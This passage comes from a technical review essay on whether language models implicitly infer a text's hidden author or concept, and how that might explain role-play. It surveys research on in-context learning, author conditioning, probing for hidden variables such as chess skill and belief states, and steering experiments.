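*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same mixture to explain how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. The paper's example prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The paper replaces the speaker with a hidden "concept" that runs through a whole document. For a short biography, the concept might be the habit of moving from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model has to infer the concept to predict the rest of a biography, and it can then infer the concept that the examples in a prompt share.

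A prompt that lists people and their nationalities is unlike any real document, since biographies don't jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name. Xie and colleagues proved that, under assumptions about how the documents arise, the most likely answer still becomes the right one as examples accumulate. Each example must provide more evidence about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples take away. The result matters for role-play because a prompt that introduces a character may also look little like anything in the training text.

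Experiments tested the idea on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Extra examples didn't help when all the training documents came from a single concept, presumably because training had never required the model to infer which concept a document came from. They also didn't help when the model was trained on random sequences containing every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, so variety alone wasn't enough.

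The models also failed when the prompt came from a concept that was absent from training. This is a problem for the account of role-play because users often invent characters, and a mixture can only shift weight among possibilities that already have some. A model could still play an invented character if it had learned traits such as dialect, profession and temper separately and could combine them in new ways. Xie and colleagues suggest a similar solution for tasks, in which a model learns a concept's content separately from its syntax, but they did not test it.

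The work of Riechers and colleagues also makes it harder to separate speaker inference from ordinary use of context, because S can stand for a task, a topic or a genre as well as a person. They list language, genre, author and attitude as things a reader can identify one after another. The same mathematics applies to all of these, so only measurements on real text can show whether authors matter more than topics.

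### What the optimum leaves open

In the two-writer example, the posterior for A is 9ˢ / (1 + 9ˢ), where s is how many more times "aye" has appeared than "yes". Chedid (2026) works through a nearly identical case in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* and calls such a tally a sufficient summary, because nothing else in the text would improve the prediction. A network that keeps this tally predicts as well as possible, yet it seems a stretch to say it has a concept of A. Even a model that looks only at the latest answer and assigns probability 0.82 to a repeat gets its average loss down to 0.68 bits.

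Copying earlier words isn't enough when a speaker has several habits. Suppose A also prefers "wee" to "small" by nine to one, and B the reverse. After a single "aye", the best predictor gives "wee" a probability of 0.82 wherever one of those two words is due, although "wee" hasn't appeared yet. A learned association between "aye" and "wee" could produce the same prediction. But a hundred such habits make 4,950 pairs of words to associate, whereas a single running estimate of the speaker covers them all. This makes an internal estimate of the speaker an attractive solution for a network with limited capacity, but not a necessary one, because log loss depends only on the predictions, not on how the network makes them. Ortega and colleagues note that training runs with different starting points can produce different internal mechanisms, often with more states than the task needs.

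Riechers and colleagues found a case where copying is one way to identify the source. In their artificial text, each document is about either Mr. Dursley or Mr. Wonka. A transformer can use an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier "Mr." and copies the name that followed it. Recurrent networks, an older type, can't form induction heads, but one reached almost the same loss as the transformer at every position. We therefore can't tell from low loss which method a network uses. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found something like the posterior in the activations of small transformers.

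The formula also determines the best outputs only for text like the training text. One of Xie and colleagues' transformers and an older recurrent network predicted ordinary documents about equally well, with losses of 1.33 and 1.35, but on the unnatural prompts the transformer was right 81% of the time and the recurrent network 96%.

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for a network to become the best possible predictor: some setting of its parameters must produce the optimal predictions, and training must find that setting. Small transformers can come very close to optimal. Agarwal and colleagues gave them sequences that each used a new secret pairing of 20 symbols, with too many possible pairings to memorise. The models' uncertainty matched the exact calculation for an optimal predictor to within about a thousandth of a bit. Simpler feed-forward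 networks of similar size failed badly.

Results for large language models are mixed. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that the models broadly followed Bayes' rule when updating on a series of coin flips, but often started with biased expectations. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a stricter requirement, that a Bayesian predictor's probabilities shouldn't drift, on average, as it reads data drawn from its own predictions. For example, after one "aye", the probability of another is 0.82. A second "aye" would raise it to 0.89 and any other answer would lower it to 0.5, but the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is still 0.82. Large models violated this requirement, so Falck and colleagues rejected the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian. Exact agreement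 with the formula is probably too much to expect, but drift matters for role-play because a model reads its own output as it writes, and small errors could gradually change the character.

A model can also be good at one factor of the formula and bad at the other. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models a user's film ratings, described four types of user, and asked which type this user was and how they would rate another film. They scored each answer's distance from the exact answer from 0 (a perfect match) to 100. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was closer than one with 3 billion on the type of user (47 versus 61), but further off on the predicted rating (66 versus 37). The exact calculation used more detailed information than the models received, so some gap was inevitable, but that doesn't explain why the larger model did worse on ratings.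 All seven models had been through post-training, which can make a model overconfident, so this is weak evidence about base models.

Even a perfect predictor would learn only part of a person. If two texts lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows, the model can treat them identically without increasing its loss, even if very different people wrote them. Inferring a novelist's eye colour doesn't reduce the loss unless the colour affects later words, and inferring a conviction that surfaces once in a thousand pages reduces it very little. If a user asks the character about either, the model will still answer, but training has done little to make that answer accurate.

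## How much knowing the author improves prediction in practice

In the two-writer example, ignoring the author increased the prediction loss by about half a bit per answer because the writers had opposite habits. Real authors mostly use the same language in the same way, so knowing the author should reduce the loss per word by less. Published measurements of the reduction range from almost nothing to nearly one bit per token, and much of that variation seems to come from what else the model receives along with the author's identity.

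### Giving a model someone's earlier posts

The largest improvement in prediction comes from social media. Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022) collected Facebook posts and tweets by about 100,000 people for *Human Language Modeling*. They built a model called HaRT from a small version of GPT-2. HaRT reads one person's posts in order, in blocks of 1,024 tokens. After each block, it updates the user state, a list of numbers that summarises the person's posts so far and affects how HaRT processes the next block. For comparison, they fine-tuned ordinary GPT-2 on the same collection, one post at a time.

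Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss. A model with a perplexity of 48 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 48 equally likely tokens. On posts by 2,000 people who were not in the training data, GPT-2 trained on social media had a perplexity of 48.5. HaRT's was 26.1, which reduced the loss by 0.89 bits per token. GPT-2 without any social media training had a perplexity of 116.4, so learning how people write there in general had already reduced the loss by 1.26 bits per token.

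Knowing the author can't account for all of the 0.89 bits. The training posts averaged at most about 46 tokens, so GPT-2 nearly always had little earlier text to predict from. HaRT had up to several thousand tokens, and almost any extra text helps a little, for example by showing whether the posts come from Twitter or Facebook. One person's posts also tend to share topics. Someone who writes about a football club will mention its players again, and a model can predict their names by copying them from earlier posts, without estimating who the person is.

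A fair test would have the model predict each post three times: after reading earlier posts by the same person, after reading the same number of tokens by a stranger, and after reading the same number by a stranger who writes about the same subject. The difference in accuracy between the first and third predictions would show how much the author matters apart from topic and length. Soni and colleagues didn't run this control, either in 2022 or in their later work with a larger model.

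HaRT's perplexity was 51% of GPT-2's for people whose other posts were in the training data, and 57% for new people. Most of the gain therefore came from reading a person's posts at test time. More history also helped, with a big improvement from two blocks to four and a smaller one from four to eight. The formula predicts diminishing returns if the model is identifying a person, but a longer context usually has diminishing returns anyway.

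Research on identifying authors comes closer to the missing control. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's log-probabilities to measure how well the style of one text transfers to another, and so to judge whether the same person wrote both. The method could hardly work unless a text by the same author usually helped prediction more than a text by someone else. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a related method in which Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 picked the right author out of ten about 85% of the time on film reviews and blog posts. These results show that a text contains information about its author and that a general language model can use it. They don't show how much it improves prediction in bits, and some of the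 information may come from topic rather than style, since bloggers often return to the same subjects.

### Separating the author from the topic

An older experiment avoids the problem of extra text. Delasalles, Lamprier and Denoyer (2019), in *Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models*, trained a recurrent network on scientific publications and another on *New York Times* articles. One version of each network also learned a vector (a list of numbers) for each author and took it as input before the first word. Both versions received the same words of each document, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of telling a predictor who the author is.

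| Extra information | Text to predict | Perplexity without it | Perplexity with it | Bits saved per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's earlier posts | Facebook posts and tweets | 48.5 | 26.1 | 0.89 |
| A vector for the author | Scientific publications | 53.8 | 48.0 | 0.16 |
| A vector for the author | *New York Times* articles | 112.4 | 100.1 | 0.17 |
| A vector for the author | Scientific publications written after the training data | 80.7 | 77.2 | 0.06 |
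| A vector for the author | *New York Times* articles written after the training data | 114.5 | 113.1 | 0.02 |

The author vector improved prediction less than a fifth as much as the earlier posts did. When the researchers trained the network on each author's earlier documents and tested it on later ones, most of the improvement disappeared. An author's style probably doesn't change that fast, so the vectors must have held a good deal of information about what each author was writing about at the time.

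If the model without the vector were good at inferring the author, even a saving of 0.17 bits per token couldn't last through a long document. For an author who wrote one document in a thousand, a name can save at most about 10 bits in total, and at that rate the model would reach the limit after about 60 tokens. The documents in this experiment were fairly short.

*The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) compares how well authors and topics predict the words in papers from a machine learning conference. A model that gave each author a fixed set of word frequencies predicted new papers clearly worse than models based on topics. So topic seems to matter more than author, at least for scientific papers. But these models only count words and ignore their order, so they miss much of what people mean by style.

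Novels give better evidence about style. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small GPT-2 from scratch on the books of each of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each model got 643,041 tokens, and the researchers trained it until its log loss on those books fell to 3.0. They then measured its loss on a held-out book by the same author and on books by the other seven. They repeated the process ten times with randomly chosen books. Using the same amount of text for every author provides the control that HaRT lacked, although here the text is in the training data rather than in the context.

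The author's own model always predicted the held-back book best, so choosing the model with the lowest loss identified the author every time. The gap in loss was also highly reliable, with t-statistics (the gap divided by its uncertainty) from 16 for Dickens to 51 for Austen. However, a t-statistic doesn't give the size of the gap in bits, and the paper shows the losses only in graphs.

Novelists also have favourite subjects, so Stropkay and colleagues retrained the models on altered versions of the books. The models reliably distinguished six of the eight authors when given only content words, such as nouns and verbs. With only function words, such as "the" and "of", they distinguished five. With every word replaced by its part of speech, they distinguished three. Function words depend much less on subject than nouns do, so the five successes are good evidence that authors differ in more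 than topic. Function words aren't a perfect control, though, because they include pronouns, and a book narrated by "I" uses different pronouns from a book about "she".

The *Oz* books provide another check because L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote about the same imaginary country. Models trained on their *Oz* books distinguished the two authors, even on a book by each that was not set in Oz. They also attributed the disputed fifteenth *Oz* book, first published under Baum's name, to Thompson, as most scholars now do.

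This is convincing evidence that an author's habits affect prediction even when the subject stays the same. It is weaker evidence about large language models, because these small models hadn't learned any English beforehand. Part of the gap may come from ordinary words that happened to appear in one author's books but not another's, which a model trained on the whole web would already have learned. Author models can also fail when the type of text changes. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, describes a network that won the English and Greek parts of a 2015 authorship competition but did badly on the Dutch part, where the known and disputed texts came from very different genres.

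### A larger model with the author's other texts

A larger model might work out most of what it needs from the document itself. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, tested this idea by training simple classifiers on the activations of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Six tasks were about a single document, such as predicting the star rating from a review or the sentiment of a tweet. The other two were about the person, predicting a blogger's occupation and age. They report no perplexities, so their work doesn't show whether the saving of 0.89 bits would shrink in a bigger model.

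The researchers compared the original Llama with two versions they trained further on the same texts by about 110,000 authors. One version was trained on the documents separately, and the other on each author's documents joined together. The table shows each model's scores with and without the author's other texts. Age scores are correlations, and the rest are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy out of 100. The scores for the six document tasks are averaged.

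| Further training | Author's other texts included? | Document tasks | Occupation | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 61.5 | 47.5 | 0.826 |
| None | Yes | 59.7 | 53.6 | 0.853 |
| Documents separate | No | 63.0 | 50.6 | 0.835 |
| Documents separate | Yes | 60.8 | 54.0 | 0.855 |
| Documents grouped by author | No | 62.9 | 47.4 | 0.839 |
| Documents grouped by author | Yes | 63.0 | 54.7 | 0.858 |

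Giving the original Llama the author's other texts lowered its score on every document task and raised it on both tasks about the person. After training on texts grouped by author, the model beat the original on all eight tasks. But on the document tasks, Llama did just as well on average after training on separate documents, as long as it was given each test document alone. For these tasks, grouping mainly kept the other texts from lowering the score.

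An author's other texts do help a model make predictions about a single document. When the researchers fine-tuned the original Llama for each task, including these texts raised scores on all four review tasks by 1 to 4 points. In one example, a reviewer recommends a DVD to anyone who has trouble falling asleep. The model took this for praise until it had the same person's other reviews, which complain about boring films. The model could also rely too heavily on the other reviews. After reading several complaints by one restaurant reviewer, it predicted a very low rating for a review that plainly praised the food. Someone who usually complains is less likely to be pleased, but the praise should have outweighed that expectation.

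### Labelling the source

Developers could also give a model the source of every document during training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) points out that developers normally discard details such as the web address and the author's name. A web address is only a rough substitute for an author, since thousands of people may write for one site, but it allows much larger tests.

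In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten question-answering tests, against 55.7 for a model trained on the same amount of text without domain names. A model trained without them needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so adding domain names reduced the data needed by a third.

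Yet the labels didn't improve prediction of unlabelled text, where perplexity was 13.3 after training with labels and 13.2 after training without them. Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, so the test scores didn't depend on what the names meant. Topic labels written by another language model were about as good, and Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help by grouping related documents. The model did learn to connect real names with ways of answering. On one test of common-sense questions without worked examples, it scored 61% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 54% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

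Fan and colleagues included the full URL with 90% of documents throughout training. Training perplexity fell faster with URLs, but not with quality scores or with labels for topic and format. Because the model could see the URL while predicting the text, this measures the benefit of being told the source. The limit on how many bits a label can save would explain the difference. Knowing which of 576 combinations of topic and format a document has can save at most about 9 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per token in a thousand-token document. A full URL can almost identify the page, and often includes words from its title, so it can save much more.

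When test questions came with five worked examples, Fan and colleagues' model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Without the examples, there was hardly any difference. They also tried Gao and colleagues' training schedule and found no gain, possibly because they used different data and tests, so the size of the speed-up is still uncertain.

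Higuchi and colleagues, whose artificial grammars were described earlier, suggest why labels might help only with longer prompts. They trained linear probes to read the grammar from the network's activations. After about five tokens, the probes did little better than chance on models trained with detailed labels, but clearly better on models trained without any. After 50 or 100 tokens, the difference had mostly disappeared. Training with labels therefore seems to have weakened the models' ability to infer the grammar from a short text. These models also failed to complete sequences grammatically when the prompt was short.

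If models infer the source because labels are missing, this result is expected. When a label already identifies the source, training doesn't reward the network for extracting clues about its identity from the opening words.

Gao and colleagues found a similar result on real text. A model trained only on pages labelled with an address at the top averaged 50.3 when they tested it without labels, well below the ordinary model's 55.7. This may just be because the model had never seen an unlabelled page. That objection doesn't apply to Higuchi and colleagues' result, because their unlabelled training sequences began with the same blank markers as the test sequences.

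Higuchi and colleagues also found that, when tested without labels, models trained with labels had practically the same prediction loss as models trained without them. This held at every position they checked, including early ones where the label-trained models had barely identified the grammar. They suggest a trade-off, in which labels make it easier to learn how each grammar continues but harder to learn which grammar produced the text. However, the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly. Perhaps knowing the grammar hardly helps predict the next token so early in a sequence, and matters only for producing a whole sequence without a mistake.

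## Small models that infer a hidden author or player

Higuchi and colleagues generated all the text themselves, so they could check whether a network had identified a grammar. Other researchers have taken the same approach with authors, reviewers and chess players. They train a small network on text that omits a fact they know about its source, then look for that fact in the network's activations.

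### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

The simplest case is an imaginary encyclopedia whose authors disagree about basic facts. A-type and B-type authors believe different sets of statements, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. For each article, a program picks an author type at random and writes ten statements that such an author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles and trained an LSTM on them without author labels. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, called its state, as its memory of the text so far. This LSTM's state had 512 numbers.

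When the trained network wrote articles, 31% contained only statements an A-type author would make, 33% contained only statements a B-type author would make, and the other 36% could only have come from an O-type author. If the A-type and B-type sets of statements are the same size and don't overlap, a network that ignored the author and drew equally from both sets would use only one set in about one article in 500.

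A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of new articles, which is probably the highest accuracy possible. If each token is a whole statement, an O-type author's first five statements all come from one set about one time in 16. Even a perfect reader would guess wrong in those cases, so its accuracy would also be about 98%. But the task is very easy, because the network only has to keep track of whether any A statement has appeared and whether any B statement has, which requires much less than a model of an author.

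To test whether the state controls the writing, Andreas started the network from its average state on A-type articles. It then produced A-type statements 89% of the time, and the remaining samples were O-type. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because everything an LSTM retains about earlier text passes through its state, so replacing the state should be expected to change the output. Averaging over many articles helps a little, since it blurs the particular statements and leaves mostly what the articles have in common. Still, the experiment didn't separate the author's type from everything else in the state. Andreas also points out that real authors don't write random lists of facts, and that real language models don't infer their authors so cleanly.

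### A neuron for the reviewer's opinion

Product reviews are structured like the encyclopedia articles, in that each review usually has one author with one overall opinion. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes the network with the sentiment neuron that Andreas cites. It was an LSTM with 4,096 units that read Amazon reviews one byte (roughly one character) at a time. The researchers found the neuron by accident when they were training a classifier to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, with a penalty for using many units, and noticed that the classifier relied heavily on one.

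On IMDB film reviews, a classifier using all 4,096 units was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for that neuron alone. So the network had stored nearly everything it retained about sentiment in that one neuron. Radford and colleagues say why this happened is an open question. They suggest that sentiment is a large part of what a review contains, so knowing it helps to predict the text, and that the arithmetic of an LSTM may make it more likely that a concept gets its own unit. The first suggestion is a small-scale version of the explanation for role-play, but they didn't measure how much the neuron reduced the loss.

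With the neuron held at 1, the network wrote positive reviews, such as one beginning "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it wrote negative ones, including a complaint about a blank package that was "a waste of time and money". Some samples were less clear, such as a negative review that opens with "Great little item" and then says the item is hard to attach to a crib. The paper prints a few random samples and doesn't count how often the intervention worked.

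The sentiment neuron tracks the speaker's mood, whereas a representation of the speaker should stay fairly constant as that mood changes. Sentiment can differ between reviews by the same person, who might love a hammock and hate a phone cable. It can also change within a review, and Radford and colleagues describe the neuron's value as a running estimate of the local sentiment. In an example from OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the network reads "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", and the value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence.

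The neuron also depended on the kind of text the network was trained on. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, where service and atmosphere matter more than they do for products, a classifier using the whole network was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 95.6% for one that counted short sequences of words. Radford and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect a model trained on novels to represent the exact sentiment of a review. By the same reasoning, a model should learn to infer the facts about speakers that affect its training text, and may miss others.

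### How strong the players are

A chess player's strength is closer to a personal trait, because it stays roughly the same throughout a game. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the moves, written as text like "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict them one character at a time, without being given the rules or rewarded for winning. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, still made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a random sample of 100 of its games, every one had diverged from all the training games by the tenth turn, so it wasn't replaying stored games.

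Lichess records each player's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, so Karvonen could train probes to predict it from the model's activations. The first probe estimated White's rating with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The untrained network's error was that low because most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900. Karvonen then got a clearer result on an easier task, telling players below 1550 from players above 2050 in the middle of the game. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the trained model and 69.3% on an untrained one. An untrained network's activations still contain scrambled information about the moves, which a probe can learn from, so training accounts for only the 21-point difference. Accuracy would be lower than 90.5% if the test included players rated between 1550 and 2050.

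The probe for skill worked best at the last of the 16 layers, while a probe for the position of the pieces reached its best performance by the twelfth. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model computes the position and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the player's strength, and that this estimate influences which move it chooses at the end.

To test this influence, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The difference is a skill vector v. Adding it to the activations x gives

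x′ = x + αv

where α sets the size of the change. Each version of the model then played 5,000 games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level, roughly 1300 Elo. The table gives win rates, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Parameters and opening | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
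| 50 million, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Twenty random opening moves are strong evidence that the players are weak, because good players don't give pieces away or move them about aimlessly. A model that follows the mixture formula shifts its posterior towards weak players and gives a high probability to the moves a weak player would make next, so it plays badly. When Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, the probe classified 99.4% of them as low skill. Adding the skill vector counteracts this misleading evidence, and the larger model recovers much of its strength.

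On a normal board, there is no misleading evidence about the player's strength to correct. The average rating in the training games was 1690, which Karvonen puts above the model's own ability, so raising the model's estimate of the player's strength can improve its play only a little. A model can't produce grandmaster moves if it never learned how to find them, even when it expects the player to make them. The same limit should apply to other characters, such as a brilliant physicist played by a model that doesn't know enough physics.

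Adding the vector is the more convincing of the two interventions. Many kinds of damage would make a chess model lose, and Karvonen checked for this only by confirming that at least 98% of moves stayed legal. Accidental changes are much less likely to make a model win more often, although the table shows the best of several settings that Karvonen tried. The results also have other possible explanations. The probe learned from normal games, so it might classify any sufficiently strange game as weak. The vector might make the model prefer sound moves directly, without changing any estimate of the players. Even with the vector, the larger model won far less often after random openings than on a normal board, perhaps because the positions were unfamiliar.

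It is also unclear whether the model estimates each player's strength separately or makes one estimate for the whole game. Online chess sites usually pair players of similar ability, so one estimate would be nearly as useful as two. Karvonen added the vector at every character, including the opponent's moves, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities. *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines how another chess transformer, Maia-2, simulates players of different strengths.

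### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A probe that sorts players into strong and weak gives only a best guess, but the mixture formula requires a probability for every possible speaker. Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer's activations contain all of these probabilities. They call the full set a belief state, though the term doesn't imply that the network believes anything in the ordinary sense.

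Their text came from hidden Markov models. These are simple programs that move at random between hidden states and produce a letter at each step. One of them, called Mess3, has three states, and each state has a favourite letter: A, B or C. The transformer saw only the letters. If η is the row of probabilities for the hidden states so far, and the next letter is x, the new probabilities are

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

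The table T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state while producing the letter x. The denominator adds up the entries of the numerator (1 is a column of ones), so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule, adjusted to allow the hidden state to change.

*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), which extends the experiment to networks of different sizes, uses a version of Mess3 in which the hidden state stays the same 90% of the time and produces its favourite letter 85% of the time. The ideal predictor's beliefs then change like this:

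| Letters so far | State that prefers A | State that prefers B | State that prefers C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete uncertainty. Every new letter moves the point. Shai and colleagues plotted the ideal belief after every possible sequence of letters. The points formed a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, because each letter squeezes and shifts the whole set of points in the same way.

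The researchers predicted that the same fractal would appear inside a transformer trained on Mess3. They used linear regression to find the plane in the 64-dimensional activation space that best matched the ideal beliefs, and the activations formed the predicted pattern. The controls matter because a flexible enough method can find almost any shape in high-dimensional data. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a regression fitted on 20% of the sequences also placed the other 80% correctly. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

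A second source, with five hidden states, produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. The second bit is random whatever the first was, so a predictor could discard the first bit and still predict the second equally well, but it would then get the third wrong half the time. The transformer retained information about the first bit. Distances between its activations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but matched distances between next-bit predictions poorly, at 0.31. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. This gives some support to the account of role-play, because a speaker's convictions may have no effect on the next word but a large effect on the page that follows.

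Shai and colleagues didn't test whether altering the beliefs changed the predictions. They mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second source perfectly without arranging its activations in this way, so good prediction doesn't guarantee the pattern. The Mess3 state also keeps changing, whereas a text's author stays the same. The paper suggests treating different users as separate sources, so that a model has to infer both who is writing and what state that person is in, but doesn't test the idea. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of unconnected sources, but the loss they measured can't show how a model stores what it has inferred.

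*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence about how a transformer computes these beliefs. Bayes' rule updates the previous belief with each new token, while a transformer's attention draws on all the earlier tokens at once. In a single-layer transformer trained on Mess3, attention treated each earlier letter as a separate piece of evidence. Each letter contributed a push towards one corner of the triangle, and the pushes grew weaker with distance, in one case by a factor of 0.55 for each step back. The sums of these pushes formed a fractal that differed from the ideal one, and the rest of the layer converted it into something very close to the ideal beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the sizes of the pushes from the source's probabilities, and the trained network matched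 them.

The first stage of this process does little more than count letters, giving recent ones more weight. So a network can estimate a hidden state from simple statistics of the context, which makes it harder to treat ordinary use of context as a rival explanation. On Mess3, the network combined those statistics into nearly the quantity that Bayes' rule requires, and that is the result that matters here.

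### Several traits at once

Tracking a probability for every possible kind of speaker soon becomes impractical as the number of traits grows. If speakers differ in five traits with three possible values each, there are 243 kinds of speaker. Storing their probabilities takes 242 numbers, since the last follows from the others. Tracking each trait separately takes two numbers per trait, or ten in all.

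Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns separate beliefs about several hidden processes or one joint belief about all of them. They ran five processes side by side and turned each combination of outputs into a single token, giving a vocabulary of 433 including a start marker. Nothing about an individual token showed that it had five parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, close to the 10 that the theory predicted for separate beliefs and far below the 135 for a full joint belief. The result was similar in a network with 480 dimensions, so the smaller network hadn't just run out of room. The beliefs about the five processes occupied nearly perpendicular planes, so the activations could change along one plane with little effect on the others.

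Keeping the beliefs separate loses no information as long as each token lets the network update them independently. The processes can still influence one another, and the network also learned separate beliefs when each process depended on the ones before it. In another experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the token with a random one. If one part of a token then looks improbable, the whole token is more likely to be noise, so the other parts become less reliable too. Separate beliefs can't capture this connection, but the networks still learned them within a few hundred training steps. At least when the noise was strong, they later used more dimensions to capture the connection. Older recurrent networks also tended to learn separate beliefs, though less consistently.

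A model might be able to play an invented character by recombining traits it had learned separately. The five-process experiment shows that prediction alone can lead a transformer to store hidden factors separately, without being told what they are. It doesn't show that the network can handle a new combination, because the training text could contain every combination. The researchers didn't steer the network either. Human traits are also correlated, as slang is with age and jargon with profession, so a model of real speakers would lose some accuracy by treating traits as independent. The noise experiment suggests that a model might treat them as independent at first and learn the correlations later.

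### From artificial sources to natural language

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than any network has. A large model would therefore have to compress it, possibly by storing separate beliefs about separate traits. Later researchers have moved closer to natural language, either by giving large language models artificial data or by hiding an artificial variable in ordinary-looking text.

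Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a small Llama model lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions matched the curve's mean and spread, although nobody had trained it specifically for this. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the predictions quickly moved to the new mean but became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to settle. The model's activations for different means lay along a curved path. Moving the activations in a straight line towards a mean of 500 made the predicted spread far too large, while following the curved path mostly avoided this. Adding a steering vector also moves activations in a straight line, so using one to change a character could alter traits that the experimenter meant to leave alone.

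In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used steering to create a hidden variable. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea added one of eight unrelated directions to its activations at each token, and the active direction was the hidden state. The states were arranged in a ring, and each lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to a neighbour. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents this way and trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone. A probe on the new model identified the active state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated.

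Each token carried only 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the state, a little less than the 0.16 bits per token that an author vector saved on scientific papers. A small model can therefore learn to infer a hidden fact that is about as faint as authorship. However, a comparison model trained on text in which the state jumped at random, instead of moving to a neighbour, did almost as well, at 52%. Most of the first model's success therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and only a little from knowing how the state tends to change. Even a model trained on unsteered text identified the state better than chance, because the directions correspond to features of ordinary language. Jerpelea didn't test whether changing the model's estimate would change its writing.

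Hidden variables that nobody planted are harder to find. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, for groups of features that form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, as it should if the shape represents a belief. Steering gave weak support to only one of the five, which scored 0.42, compared with 0.36 for a randomly chosen group of features. Its corners seem to correspond to first-, second- and third-person writing, which is related to who is speaking but is more a matter of grammar than identity. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

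In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model read short stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Probes on the model's activations from reading the story without the questions predicted its answers with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering also changed the answers, though pushing towards sadness raised anger as well. These emotions describe the story as a whole, like the sentiment of a review, and the researchers acknowledge that not studying individual characters is a limitation. The model had also been through post-training, so the result is weak evidence about what prediction alone produces.

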